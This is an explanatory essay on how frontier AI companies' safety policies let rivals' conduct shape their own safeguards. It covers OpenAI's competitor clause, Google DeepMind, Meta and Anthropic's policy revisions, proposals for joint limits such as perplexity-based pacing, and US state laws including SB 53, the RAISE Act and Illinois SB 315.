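OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company might weaken its safeguards because of a rival. It was dated April 15, 2025, and insiders complained that same month that OpenAI had cut its testing time. The policy covers "severe harm," meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It deals with three AI abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI calls an ability "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. The company promises not to release a model with a High ability until safeguards have made the risk small enough. A model with a Critical ability also needs safeguards during development.

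### OpenAI's competitor clause

The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
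- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

According to Fortune (2025), the clause immediately drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because it is easiest to meet when the rival has been most reckless. Suppose a rival's unguarded model would help 90% of the attackers who try it, and the rest turn to OpenAI's. If OpenAI's safeguards fail to stop 1% of those, 90.1% of attackers get help from one model or the other. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they failed to stop 20%, the total would rise to 92%, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. Without the rival's model, the same change would add 19 points.

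If ten companies relaxed their safeguards in this way, about 99% of attackers would get help, compared with 91% if all ten kept their safeguards strict. Each company could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reason the same way when they join a dangerous race.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival is a firmer limit. Companies that all made this promise could not keep undercutting one another, because none could become the least careful. But the least careful developer in the world would then set the minimum level of protection for everyone else.

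OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The clause's three conditions don't apply to that judgment, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

In May 2026, OpenAI said that the 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. In that case, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused part of its training, and there is no public record that it has ever used the competitor clause.

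### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This statement was broader than OpenAI's clause because it put the whole policy in doubt and set no conditions.

The corresponding paragraph of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published April 17, 2026) omits that warning and says only that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. But the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable now take rivals into account. When someone could misuse a model to cause severe harm, Google DeepMind considers what similar models are publicly available and how well their makers protect them. If those models have few protections, the framework says, the risk added by Google's own release "is likely low."

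Google DeepMind doesn't list rivals' models among the factors it considers when deciding whether to release a model that could greatly speed up AI research. But it may consider its security against theft of such a model adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models, so a competitor's weak protections can count in Google's favor in that decision.

Meta also looks at its rivals' models, but it does so to anticipate risks and decide what to test. It published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 8, 2026, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the framework, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones. The comparison could lead to more caution as easily as less, for instance if a similar model elsewhere had caused harm.

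### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The table shows how three versions handle cases where the company's own safeguards aren't ready.

| Version | What Anthropic would do | If a rival went ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an "extreme emergency" |
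| 2.2, May 2025 | Restrict release and further training | Might lower the safeguards it required |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No general promise to pause | Keep existing protections; treat stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry |

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) explicitly rejected the argument that rivals' dangerous models could justify its own. It measured a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom." It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed an exception in emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

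In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI found that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, or was about to. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause came about six months after Anthropic broadened its exception, and was stricter in that it required OpenAI to remain safer than its rival.

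Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Its main reason was a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone is put at a disadvantage while others continue. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

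Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals: it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and a single company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards. The research organization RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments' top-priority hacking operations was "currently not possible." Even a company without competitors might have revised a promise that would have required it to pause until someone solved that problem.

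Some delays under the new policy still depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic builds a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to delay until it does at least as well. The bar for "highly capable" is very high, since the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

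Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader in that position will choose the lowest level of safety. The policy is therefore firmest where race models suggest that caution puts a company at the least disadvantage.

### Do the clauses show that rivals set the safety margin?

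OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published safety rules under which another company's behavior can change how much protection they consider necessary. This makes the rules unusually direct evidence about the companies' motives.

Anthropic's 2026 revision does well on the timing and records tests because the company cited competition when it made the change. It also passes the gain test, since a company that hasn't promised to pause can keep developing. The comparison test is less clear because of the technical problems Anthropic described. Anthropic said it feared losing its influence over AI safety, which is different from fearing that it would go out of business.

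It's also debatable whether the safety margin shrank. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its commitments about future ones. They had always doubted that the company would pause, but they think the promise to do so made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing, and that dropping the promise makes such a release more likely. If so, the promise was part of the safety margin even though Anthropic had never invoked it.

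Williams and Freund are mildly favorable to the revision. They argue that a company that retained the promise and honored it would fall behind, while one that retained it but planned to use the exception would have a reason to understate how much danger its models added. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the changes abandon earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

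The argument about influence is hard to assess because almost any company in a race could make it. It is most convincing when a company could not slow the others by stopping and would do something valuable with its position. This is more likely to be true of one of several equal leaders than of a clear leader, whose pause reduces the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Companies' use of these clauses is an imperfect guide to whether they are only for rare emergencies, because a company can avoid invoking a clause by rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." OpenAI also made a substantial change in April 2025 without using its new clause. It removed persuasion, the category in which it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk, from its framework. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe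 harm and that it would manage the risk in other ways, but did not mention rivals.

If a company's real concern is that acting alone achieves nothing, it should strengthen its safeguards once rivals do. Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if the cost is comparable, though not necessarily to delay a release to do so. OpenAI's clause permits only a reduction in safeguards, and Google's example concerns only rivals with few protections. A company that relaxed its safeguards after a competitor's launch and kept them low after the competitor improved would appear to have wanted an excuse.

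A law that applied to every developer would solve the collective action problem, so a company's lobbying is also revealing. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic has done less to push for strong regulation than its own argument calls for. They also worry that other companies will copy its weaker commitments but not the detailed risk reports it introduced at the same time. Under the new policy, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others already pose a similar danger, it must publish its comparison with competitors. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the decision. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, though the company still writes the analysis itself.

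### Attempts to slow down together

If companies are weakening their safety rules because they can't rely on one another, an agreement could remove that reason. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It gives OpenAI and Anthropic little assurance about what Google will do, so it does little to change their reasons for having clauses about rivals.

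Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on November 30, suggesting that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

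The proposal needs a way to measure ability that rivals can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If the probability were one in four, the perplexity would be 4, so a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is useful because it gives a single number to compare, and companies already calculate something close to it during training.

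Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with others, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. This last objection is serious because companies could keep racing in the stage of training that OpenAI had paused that summer.

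The exchange shows that OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to discuss limits in public, but neither has yet accepted a binding one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on rivals getting early warning, and a measure that a company can game would not provide it, even if every company had signed in good faith.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar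 law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it will require an independent audit of each large developer every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws sets a minimum safety standard like the one an airliner must meet before it can be sold. They mainly require a company to publish a policy and follow it, so the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closest, because it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state removed that ban from the final law.

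California requires a company that changes its safety framework to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, but doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A company can therefore weaken its policy in response to a rival without breaking the law. If the published framework already had a clause allowing weaker safeguards in response to a competitor, a company that used the clause would still be following its framework.

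The laws may not enforce the policies that contain the clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate framework for meeting their legal duties. OpenAI's, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published in May 2026. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If it dropped one of those practices, it would probably be breaking a promise but not the law.

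The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 18 hours. That amount would hardly deter a company that believed it would lose the market if it delayed by a month, although the company might care about the publicity.

California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside the law's definition unless their developers choose to include them. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds," so a voluntary policy can cover models that the law doesn't.

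The laws are more useful against cuts that a company would prefer to hide. When a developer must publish its rules and explain any change, investigators have a dated record to compare with a rival's launch. They seldom have such a record of a decision to drop a test. Employees who report a company for ignoring its rules have legal protection. The Illinois audits could also help rivals trust one another, if the auditors publish enough for each company to see whether the others kept their promises. OpenAI's clause depends on confirming what a competitor has done, and for now OpenAI would have to rely largely on what that competitor chose to disclose.
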